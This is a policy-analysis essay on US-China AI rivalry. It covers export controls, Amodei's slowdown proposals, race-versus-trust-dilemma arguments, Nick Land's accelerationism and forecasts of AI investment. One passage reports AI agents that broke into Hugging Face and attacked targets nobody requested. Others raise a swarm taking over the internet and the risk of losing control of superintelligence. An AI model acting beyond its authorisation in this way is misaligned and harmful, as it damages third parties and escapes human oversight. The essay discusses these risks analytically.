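American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 plan. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

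The National Security Commission on AI gave the argument official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission warned that the United States was underprepared for Chinese competition, and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was among the officials behind the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022.

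Lobbying does not fully explain those controls, which came a month before ChatGPT. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, gives a more technical explanation in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Between 2018 and 2020, research on scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's computing power and its performance) convinced him that computing power would matter greatly in international affairs. He says he could not prove this to anyone in 2021.

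After ChatGPT's release, some officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Companies cited the race as a reason to oppose regulation. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and gave competition with it as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

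Transformer allows that some of these people sincerely believe in the race, and a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. But companies have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and therefore by selling chips. Amodei argues that filling Chinese data centres with American chips endangers America's lead far more than a state law regulating the largest AI companies would. The need to beat China is a poor guide to chip policy if it can justify both selling chips and withholding them.

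### Export controls and the H200

The first version of the export controls, in October 2022, let Nvidia design new chips that met the limits and were about as good for AI as the restricted ones. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of RAND says this mistake delayed the controls' impact by a year, until Washington changed the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek had also reportedly bought 20,000 Nvidia chips before the controls took effect. Heim expected the controls to affect Chinese firms late, once training a leading model required far more chips than they had stockpiled.

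Americans still disagree about whether the controls have worked. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional committee that they had already limited China's ability to produce advanced AI chips at scale. In a written answer to the same committee, a witness cited the founder of DeepSeek as saying that Chinese laboratories need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get the same result (U.S. Congress, 2025). The journalist Sebastian Mallaby came back from China convinced that the controls had failed (The Wire China, *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously*, 2026).

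They are partly judging the controls by different standards. The controls have plainly not stopped China from building strong models, but China's large shortage of computing power is what one would expect if the controls had slowed it down. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without the controls.

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo puts the damage from export controls to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, though he shows no calculation. He notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. He also argues that the controls prevent any international regime for AI safety, because none can work without China. That now looks too strong, since the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 with the controls still in force. But they have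 not agreed on any limits, so he may still be right about more demanding agreements.

In December 2025 Trump loosened the policy by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers. The US government was to take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026). In an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

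Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. This seems right, because a government convinced that the first superintelligence would dominate the world would not let its only serious rival buy the means to build one in exchange for a quarter of the price. The decision makes more sense as part of a contest for customers. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China having a reason to make its own. But the administration has not followed his reasoning consistently either, since it restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in November 2026.

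### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the most serious attempt to combine a slowdown with American leadership. He wants slower progress for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet.

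He proposes three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he calls a pause in training "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports coordination with China on safety, including the new incident channel, but would keep the export controls.

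Amodei, whom Qian quotes, therefore argues that democracies can slow down without handing victory to China, but only by as much as their lead. This is why he wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Besides withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, he would act against smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants better protection against the theft and unauthorised distillation of American models.

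On this view, a lead gives laboratories time for tests and safety research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same case in 2024, when he wrote that the United States could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead to get safety right. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, because in it a leader with a bigger advantage can take more precautions. The argument is also political, since Anthropic holds that the countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for it, and that these countries should be democracies.

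The American lead is short, however, and the United States can use it only once. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but nearly every estimate puts the lead at less than a year. To gain that much time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or China would have to slow down as well. This is why distillation matters so much to his plan. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help. That lead would provide roughly the year Amodei wants, but only if American firms could cut off nearly all of that help.

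Qian doubts that Washington would ever agree to use up its lead. When she asked people there how far ahead of China would be far enough, none had a clear answer, and in practice they seemed to want the largest lead possible. Some ways to enlarge the lead also defeat its purpose, such as letting AI speed up AI research, the process that first alarmed Amodei. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the government in charge cares about safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

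A larger American lead may also give China more reason to hurry. If Beijing expects Washington to use its lead to dictate terms, China's best chance to catch up is when American laboratories slow down for safety. Amodei could answer that China will hurry in any case, and that it can do less harm with fewer chips. The disagreement is then about whether Beijing's effort depends on what Washington does.

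Supporting export controls does not require hostile language. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about the controls but thinks Amodei's "aggressively adversarial framing" makes a good outcome less likely.

### How a belief in the race could come true

In 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei warned that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", as Triolo recalls. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one, and worried that either could lead developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

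Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He calls it a dangerous fiction because it could be self-fulfilling. American leaders announce a race and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials conclude that Washington regards AI as decisive and intends to keep it for itself, so they spend more and become more secretive. Americans then cite the spending and secrecy as proof that they were right about the race.

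In the stag hunt described earlier, a small loss of confidence might be enough to start a race. With a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each state held back only if it was at least 55 per cent sure that the other would. If American speeches and export rules reduced Beijing's confidence that Washington would hold back from 60 to 50 per cent, Beijing would race, even though its aims and the technology had not changed.

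In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe the contest for superintelligence as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. They grant the two main assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a state about to lose the race faces a threat to its survival and has reason to attack before its rival finishes. Racing also leaves less time to work out how to keep the systems under control, and whoever controls the winning system could use it against democracy at home. Because the assumptions used to justify racing also make it dangerous, they conclude that cooperation is preferable and achievable.

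The argument is a problem for advocates of racing. If superintelligence is decisive, the race could provoke a war, and if it is not, there is much less need to win. But the argument applies only if both governments see the danger. Rendall and colleagues think that officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely but carelessness more likely. A government that puts the risk of losing control of superintelligence at a few per cent would still see the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

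Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn that the United States could lose the race or provoke a war, or that both countries could lose control of the AI they build. They think a war could start through miscalculation as well as deliberate attack, because AI capabilities are hard to observe and each government could believe it was the stronger. Taiwan adds to the risk of war because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. On the risk of losing control, they cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

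They do not think that China is yet trying, "at any rate in public", to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They fear that American policy could change this.

There is little evidence that American talk of a race has already changed Chinese behaviour. China made technological self-reliance a national priority in 2016 and announced its ambition to lead the world in AI in 2017, well before the US chip controls. Washington did not create those goals, though it may have made them more urgent. One piece of evidence comes from Transformer, which reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

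Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a reaction to four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted weekly "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around each measure. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account, usually to use or change it. For every 1,000 projects related to large language models, weekly forks rose by 143 in the group they associated with China and by 12 in the American group. The difference was greatest around the export controls. Chinese research on making AI run with less computing power also increased after 2022.

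This design cannot show that the American measures caused the increase, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. Four events is a small sample, and other things happened at the same time. For example, DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024, less than four weeks after the last measure. The researchers also tracked projects unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general rise in Chinese programming but not a separate surge of interest in AI.

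The paper's weakest point is how it tells the two countries apart. The data didn't record where programmers were, so the paper assigned all activity in the first 18 hours of the day to China and the rest to the United States. If the times are in Universal Time, as they are in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes activity from the working day in India and Europe and from the morning in New York.

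Even a perfect version of the study would not measure a race to superintelligence. Programmers who copy open models may simply want software that Washington cannot take away. This would be a reaction to American pressure, and it would make later controls less effective, but one would expect it of a country trying to depend less on its rival, whether or not that country was racing.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could share with China methods for keeping AI under control, without waiting for a treaty. This would make sense whether or not China is racing, because no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been an American problem too. The United States would have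 to choose carefully which AI methods to share, since some that make a model obey its developers also make it more useful to them.

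## Does rivalry between great powers put capital beyond political control?

Rivalry between the United States and China discourages each government from restraining its AI companies, since the other country could benefit from the restraint. The accelerationist philosopher Nick Land goes much further, arguing that artificial intelligence is part of the self-amplifying process of capital, which grows wherever political authorities fail to act together. Some historians of Europe would accept a weaker version of this claim. But in the present rivalry both governments have mostly taken more control over investment, which is hard to reconcile with Land's account.

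### China in "Meltdown"

Land first presented *Meltdown* as a talk in 1994, when he was teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick. The essay reads more like a cyberpunk novel than a philosophical paper, but it includes a loose history. Land argues that ocean shipping and more rational business methods set off a growth in trade during the Renaissance, which soon sustained itself and broke up one political order after another, from the Holy Roman Empire to the Soviet bloc. In his account, markets are now learning to "manufacture intelligence", and governments are trying to regain control.

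The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence*, an excerpt from a book on Land, summarizes his thesis that capitalism is the process by which a superintelligence comes into being. A market can be thought of as a machine that processes information, since firms respond to prices and production adjusts without anyone in charge. In Land's account, the cycle of profits and better machines eventually produces machines that can think, so advanced AI continues what markets have been doing for centuries.

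The essay's most famous sentence is "Neo-China arrives from the future", which Land never explains. He admires China's special economic zones, areas such as Shenzhen where Deng Xiaoping's government relaxed the rules on private and foreign business, and contrasts them with a Western left that sides with the state against deregulation. He predicts that the Asian boom will end the privileged position of Europe and America, and that they will respond with "neo-mercantilist panic reactions", meaning attempts to protect their industries at other countries' expense.

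The podcast Other Life considers all this remarkably prescient, citing Trump's tariffs and a chart on which China's economy had barely taken off in 1994. The chart is misleading because it shows total output in dollars, and steady exponential growth looks flat at the start of such a chart. China's economy grew by about 13 per cent in 1994, so Land was extrapolating a boom that was already visible. His forecast of Western protectionism was better, but it doesn't depend on the idea that capitalism is a form of AI.

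Land was still optimistic about China in his essay *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012), which Other Life quotes. He expected a second modernity centred outside the West, and thought it assured if China stayed roughly on course. The host of Other Life is less convinced, and expects a richer China to become more liberal and democratic and then face the same political constraints as the West. President Clinton predicted much the same in 2000, but so far his prediction has not come true.

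### Italian city-states and a Chinese hegemony

Land still admires China's political system. He has called its mixture of communism and capitalism "the greatest political engine of social and economic development the world has ever known" (quoted in Sobchak, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, 2025). But he does not want China to win outright, and he explains why in the philosopher Vincent Lê's *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*.

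Land borrows from the anthropologist Pierre Clastres the idea that human societies are always holding off something that could overwhelm them. Land identifies this threat as capitalism, which he regards as a rare failure of social control. It first escaped in northern Italy, where the city-states could not agree on what they wanted. An engineer with a new weapon could go from city to city until one bought it, and the others then had to match that city's advantage. Land concludes that capitalism works by "exploiting coordination problems".

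A new technology is more likely to survive somewhere when more authorities decide independently whether to suppress it. If each has an 80 per cent chance of suppressing it, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of surviving with one authority, 36 per cent with two and 89 per cent with ten. Military competition adds to the effect, because a city that bans a useful weapon may lose to one that adopts it.

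Land argues that imperial China was extremely good at preventing capitalism, and that it took a century of foreign humiliation to weaken that control. The Communists restored it after 1949, Deng relaxed it, and Land thinks Xi's government may be trying to tighten it again. If the West collapsed and China dominated the world, Beijing could contain capital again without worrying about falling behind.

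China's rise would therefore loosen political control over capital while there were two rival powers, because each would fear that restraint would help the other. If China became dominant, that fear would disappear and capital would come back under control. This is close to the pessimist's argument about AI governance, except that Land welcomes the failure to agree.

His argument is weaker for two great powers than for a dozen Italian cities. Two governments can negotiate, and if they adopt a common policy, they act as a single authority on the matter. In the example above, the technology's chance of survival would fall from 36 per cent back to 20. Land gives no reason to think that Washington and Beijing can never agree on such a policy.

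He also bases his fear of China on a claim that Chinese people are "congenitally disposed" to contain capital. He offers no evidence for this, and the commercial success of Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore counts against it. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the claim, because any government without rivals, including an American one, would lose less by restraining its companies, though it might not want to.

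### Which parts can be tested

Lê defends a stronger thesis than Land's historical one. He defines capitalism by two features. Competition forces producers to reinvest most of their profits in better means of production, so that improving the means becomes an end in itself. Competition also shows which improvements are real, because better technology lowers costs and raises profits. Lê thinks any being with goals does something like this to some degree, so politics can speed the process up or slow it down but cannot stop it.

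No event could refute Lê's thesis. If governments shut down every stock exchange for a century, he could call it a long delay. Land agrees with much of the thesis and compares it to Calvinism, in which people must act as though their choices matter although God has already settled the outcome. Land's suggestion that a future capitalism is acting on the present can't be tested for the same reason. These claims are metaphysical, and accepting or rejecting them doesn't change any prediction about China.

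If Land's claim about coordination is right, historians and economists should find that governments with strong rivals restrain profitable technologies less than governments without them. They should also find that these governments relax any restraints they do impose when they see themselves falling behind, and that companies can escape control by moving, or selling, to a competing power.

### Did Europe grow because it was divided?

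In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that modern growth became possible because nobody ever rebuilt an empire on Rome's scale in Europe. Rome and Han China were similar empires two thousand years ago, and both collapsed, but China reunited under the Sui dynasty in the sixth century. In Europe, central control had gone, so rival political, military, economic and religious groups had to fight, bargain and compromise (Stanford News, 2019).

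*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (Koyama 2021) traces the idea back at least to Montesquieu and David Hume. Scheidel adds a systematic use of counterfactuals, looking for moments when a small change in events might have produced a second Roman empire, such as Justinian's reconquest of Italy in the sixth century. He finds none where that was likely. Division also became harder to reverse. When the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon each tried to dominate Europe, the other powers combined against them.

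Overseas exploration illustrates the link with Land. In the fifteenth century, the Chinese court sent Admiral Zheng He on voyages across the Indian Ocean. When it later ended the programme, nobody else in China could take it over. Columbus, by contrast, was able to go to Spain after Portugal turned him down.

Historians disagree about whether political division caused Europe's economic growth. Van Zanden (2020), in his review *Walter Scheidel, Escape from Rome*, admires the book but thinks it neglects a rival explanation. Families in north-western Europe were less patriarchal than those in the old empires, and the Church came to require free consent to marriage. He suggests that people used to weaker hierarchy at home made poor subjects for an empire. More directly, the custom of dividing land equally among sons helped to break up Charlemagne's empire. If he is right, the same household institutions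 could have encouraged both political division and economic growth, and division itself might explain much less of the growth.

Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) also notes that the regions historians compare always influenced one another, which makes it hard to say which factor was decisive. India, too, was politically divided for long periods without having an industrial revolution. Political division was therefore at most one of several conditions for growth.

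Even if Scheidel is entirely right, his history only partly supports Land. Competition between European states strengthened merchants and lenders and gave people more places to take their money and ideas, but it also strengthened the states, which could demand more of their people. Koyama describes how weak medieval rulers had to bargain with their nobles, and how these bargains later became a foundation for more capable government. Armies grew as a result. By his figures, England had about 0.45 per cent of its population under arms in 1600 and 2 per cent in 1695, during a war with France. Qing China, which had no rival of its own size, had about 0.5 per cent in 1700.

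### China's curbs on its technology companies

China's recent treatment of its technology companies is a more direct test. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin on what would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators the month before. In April 2021, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. That July, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York. The same month, the government banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects.

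These measures count against Land's view, because the rivalry with the United States was already severe. Washington had put the telecommunications company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. If foreign competition prevented governments from disciplining capital, Beijing would have been unlikely to start doing so in late 2020. One could plausibly reply that China deliberately restrained businesses that do little for national power, such as payment apps and tutoring, rather than those that do a lot, such as chips. But even then, the government was using its authority over investors to compete better.

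China eased its campaign against internet platforms in stages. In April 2022 the Communist Party's Politburo promised to finish the campaign and support the platforms' development. In July 2023 the authorities fined Ant Group about 7 billion yuan, which investors took as a sign that the crackdown was over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs, including Ant's founder, Jack Ma, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

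Foreign competition explains the later stages better than the first. The Politburo made its promise in April 2022, six months before the American chip controls and seven months before ChatGPT. Shanghai was under a Covid lockdown, the property market was in trouble, and the economy grew by only about 3 per cent that year, against a target of around 5.5 per cent. Regulators also began approving new video games again that month, which did not help China compete in AI. Beijing probably wanted jobs and growth above all. By February 2025 its motives had changed somewhat. DeepSeek had just impressed observers around the world, Trump had returned with new tariffs, and Xi had an obvious use for successful AI companies.

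The best evidence for Land is in China's rules on AI. The first draft of its regulation of generative AI, in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, asked them to take effective measures to improve the data, and added the exemption for models not offered to the public. ChatGPT had appeared between the crackdown and the draft, and Chinese companies were hurrying to catch up. Fear of falling behind might well have led the government to soften the rules, though companies' complaints that nobody could meet the original standard may have been enough on their own.

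China relaxed its pressure on the companies but kept its power over them. Land himself distinguishes ordinary property, which its owner holds with a government's permission, from "sovereign property", which needs nobody's permission. He tells Lê that the Communist Party holds the whole of Chinese society as sovereign property, and that it lets markets work because it would be foolish not to. On this description, Chinese capital has never been beyond political control.

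### Rivalry as a reason for control

Rivalry between the United States and China has reduced investors' choices, whereas under the economic historian's version of Land's argument it should widen them. Since January 2025, American rules have prohibited some investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and required investors to report others. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises factories in the United States on condition that the recipients do not expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) describes almost a decade of growing American pressure, under presidents of both parties.

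Beijing has responded in kind, and its chip fund directs capital to the self-reliant supply chain that Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* describes. Chinese strategists also see companies as a way to win influence abroad. In *China's AI Strategy*, the political economist Di Dongsheng urges China to compete for other countries' markets with open-source models and low prices.

Nvidia is the nearest modern equivalent of Land's travelling engineer, because it has something both powers want. But Washington and Beijing have both limited its sales to China, and it can't easily leave the United States the way an Italian engineer could leave a city that wouldn't let him trade. Its suppliers also depend on equipment that several governments control.

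The recent past also contradicts Land's picture of hegemony. In the 1990s the United States had no serious rival, yet governments made it much easier to move money and factories across borders. Controls multiplied when a rival appeared, as hegemonic stability theory would predict. An unrivalled China might choose differently, but that would depend on what its leaders wanted.

Land can answer that he foresaw the protectionism in 1994 and that it won't last. *Meltdown* even describes an arms race between deregulation and the state. But if he takes deregulation to show that capital is winning, and controls to show only that governments are panicking, then no policy could count as evidence against his view. To make it testable, he would have to say how long governments can keep the controls in place.

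Companies can also gain influence over the governments meant to direct them. UnHerd argues that America's richest people are using the state to limit competition and secure their own position. Some companies have profited from the race with China. Transformer reports that the data company Scale AI received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and that its then head, Alexandr Wang, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. A government that depends on a few firms for its weapons and its AI may find it hard to overrule them. Still, this is a familiar kind of political power, in which particular owners win favours from the state, rather than an impersonal process that nobody controls.

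Rivalry seems to make investment easier for governments to direct but harder to reduce. A government can tell a company where to build a factory, whom to sell to and which chips to buy, and can cite national security if the company objects. It is much less likely to tell the whole industry to build less. Land is therefore more persuasive about the total amount of investment in AI than about who decides where the money goes. The total may matter more for AI governance, because a limit on frontier training would require governments to forgo something they have been subsidising.

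### Replies from people who fear AI

Many people who worry about losing control of AI agree with Land that competition can push developers to build systems nobody understands. Lê notes that Land's view also resembles the "instrumental convergence" thesis of Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, which holds that intelligent systems with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources. Lê even calls politics an AI safety project, because communism, fascism and social democracy all try to subordinate capital to human purposes.

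The disagreement is mainly about whether an intelligence that escaped human control would be worth having. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Land rejects this in *Xenosystems*, a collection of his writing from 2013 to 2017. He thinks an advanced enough mind would examine its own goals and come to value intelligence for its own sake. Even if it did, it need not value people. It might also use its intelligence for something that looks pointless to everyone else, and defeating its competitors would be evidence only of its ability to compete.

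In Land's main thought experiment, Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks refusing it means choosing stupidity. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes in his values he would accept. Land would reply that anyone who waits will lose to someone who doesn't. This is true only if a competitor is ready to take the pill at once, so the argument for haste depends on the rivalry continuing.

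Rivalry between great powers may not last. A government or company that learned to test ideas internally as well as a market does would no longer need outside competitors to improve, and could become so powerful that no one could leave or challenge it. Bostrom would call the result a singleton. Companies that win a competition also have a strong incentive to keep new rivals out. Land fears that China would contain capital if China won, but an American laboratory that won the race to superintelligence could do the same.

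## How do assumptions about China change forecasts of AI investment?

In October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected their combined capital spending for the year to reach $720–740 billion. Any forecast of their 2028 spending involves an assumption about China, even if it doesn't mention China. In the best-known forecasts, China has less effect on how much companies want to spend than on whether any government will stop them.

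### What the two countries spend

According to Tom's Hardware, the Financial Times put the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026, it put their planned spending for that year at about $725 billion, 77 per cent more. Their October results hardly changed the total. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

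Most of this money goes to AI, but some of the increase pays for higher prices instead of more machines. Meta said it had raised one of its forecasts because it expected components to cost more, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

The most detailed estimate for China comes from Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September 2026. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. It estimates American spending on data centres at around $800 billion in 2026, so China spends 15 to 20 per cent as much. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* reports a narrower count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts spending by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at about $35 billion in 2024, over $50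 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2026.

No comparable figure exists for Chinese state spending. Rhodium's survey includes three state-owned telecommunications companies, so its total already contains some public money. The latest phase of the national chip fund, spread over several years, is a little more than a third of what companies are spending in 2026 alone. Rhodium expects any larger state programme to keep favouring chips over the laboratories that build models.

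China's spending is growing faster than America's in 2026, but forecasters don't expect it to catch up. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest American cloud companies to spend $1,163 billion in 2027. Rhodium's figure for China that year would be about 17 per cent of this, roughly the same share as now. Chinese spending also buys less computing power. UDN cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the same amount of computing power costs two to four times as much capital with Chinese chips as with imported ones.

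China looks much closer to the United States in data centre capacity than in investment. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, find over 24 gigawatts of capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. The gap in capacity is probably smaller because many Chinese data centres were not built for AI and do not contain the expensive chips it uses. Published estimates of Chinese capacity also differ by a factor of 15, so forecasters can reach very different views of China's strength depending on which estimate they use.

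### Revenue, rival companies and rival states

Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to build data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 per cent, according to *679 Milliarden Dollar für die KI*. Amazon's cloud business had unfilled orders worth $578 billion, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Customers seem committed too. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that none of 180 technology executives surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budget.

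Rivalry between companies adds to this, because a customer Amazon turns away for lack of chips may go to Microsoft and stay there. A company may therefore build more than it would without competitors. Meta has no public cloud business but still plans to spend about as much as all the Chinese companies in Rhodium's estimate combined.

Rivalry between states can explain only the investments that these commercial motives would not have justified. Suppose a data centre costs 100. If its owner expects it to earn 130, the owner will build it whatever China does. If the owner expects only 90, it will build only if someone covers the shortfall, such as a government that values staying ahead of China at 10 or more. Rivalry with China would explain the investment in the second case but not the first, even if the owner often mentioned China in speeches.

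The reasons companies give for investing in AI depend heavily on the audience. Transformer documents that companies raise the Chinese threat when they want something from the US government. In October, Amazon's and Google's executives talked to shareholders about customers and costs and, by Fitzgerald's count, never mentioned superintelligence. They had good reason to focus on those subjects with shareholders, so neither kind of statement establishes why the companies invest.

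The timing of the increase is better evidence. The four companies' spending grew by an average of about 30 per cent a year, from about $40 billion in 2017, the year of China's AI plan, to roughly $250 billion in 2024. Since then it has grown by about 70 per cent a year. China's lag behind the best American models has shown no lasting change since 2023 that would explain this acceleration, while sales of AI have grown enormously. The simpler explanation is that the companies found paying customers, though fear of China might have grown without any change in the lag.

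American companies also lose little business to Chinese ones, and American cloud companies are most likely to lose customers to each other. All of China's AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Amazon alone spends more on capital than Rhodium expects the whole Chinese industry to spend.

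State rivalry probably explains more of the spending in China. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reports that ByteDance set aside a larger share of its budget for domestic chips, partly to guard against political risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to. If those chips cost more for the same work, rivalry raises spending without adding computing power.

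In the United States, rivalry with China affects AI investment mostly indirectly, through faster permits for power plants and lighter regulation. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Companies build most AI supercomputers, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of industry's leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the public sector.

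### Aschenbrenner's trillions

The most influential forecast of AI investment is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay Aschenbrenner (2024) published after leaving OpenAI. He started from the computing power used to train the largest models, which had been growing about threefold a year. He guessed that total investment would grow more slowly, roughly doubling each year, and presented the results as rough calculations.

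| Year | World AI investment | Power needed, as a share of US electricity production | Chips needed, as a share of TSMC's advanced output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. US power production is only a yardstick here, since some of the power would be used elsewhere.

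Aschenbrenner's investment figure for 2026 was too low. Rhodium's estimates for the United States and China add up to about $940 billion, and although not every data centre serves AI, the difference is large. From that level, spending would have to grow by about 46 per cent a year to reach his forecast of $2 trillion in 2028, which is slower than its recent pace. His forecast for 2030 is much bolder. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on AI infrastructure could total $10.3 trillion over the eight years from 2025 to 2032, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. Aschenbrenner forecasts that the world will spend almost that much in 2030 alone.

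His revenue forecast was slightly too optimistic. He extrapolated that a large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The comparison with Chinese revenue implies that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $107 billion by the autumn. Google's cloud revenue is now above $120 billion a year, but it includes a lot of ordinary computing. Investment has therefore exceeded his forecast while revenue has fallen short of it, which makes the spending harder to sustain.

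Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, counts this as a success and reports that buyers of large gas turbines now wait up to six years. But his essay also claimed that gas-fired plants could be built in about two years, so he underestimated how hard it would be to get more power.

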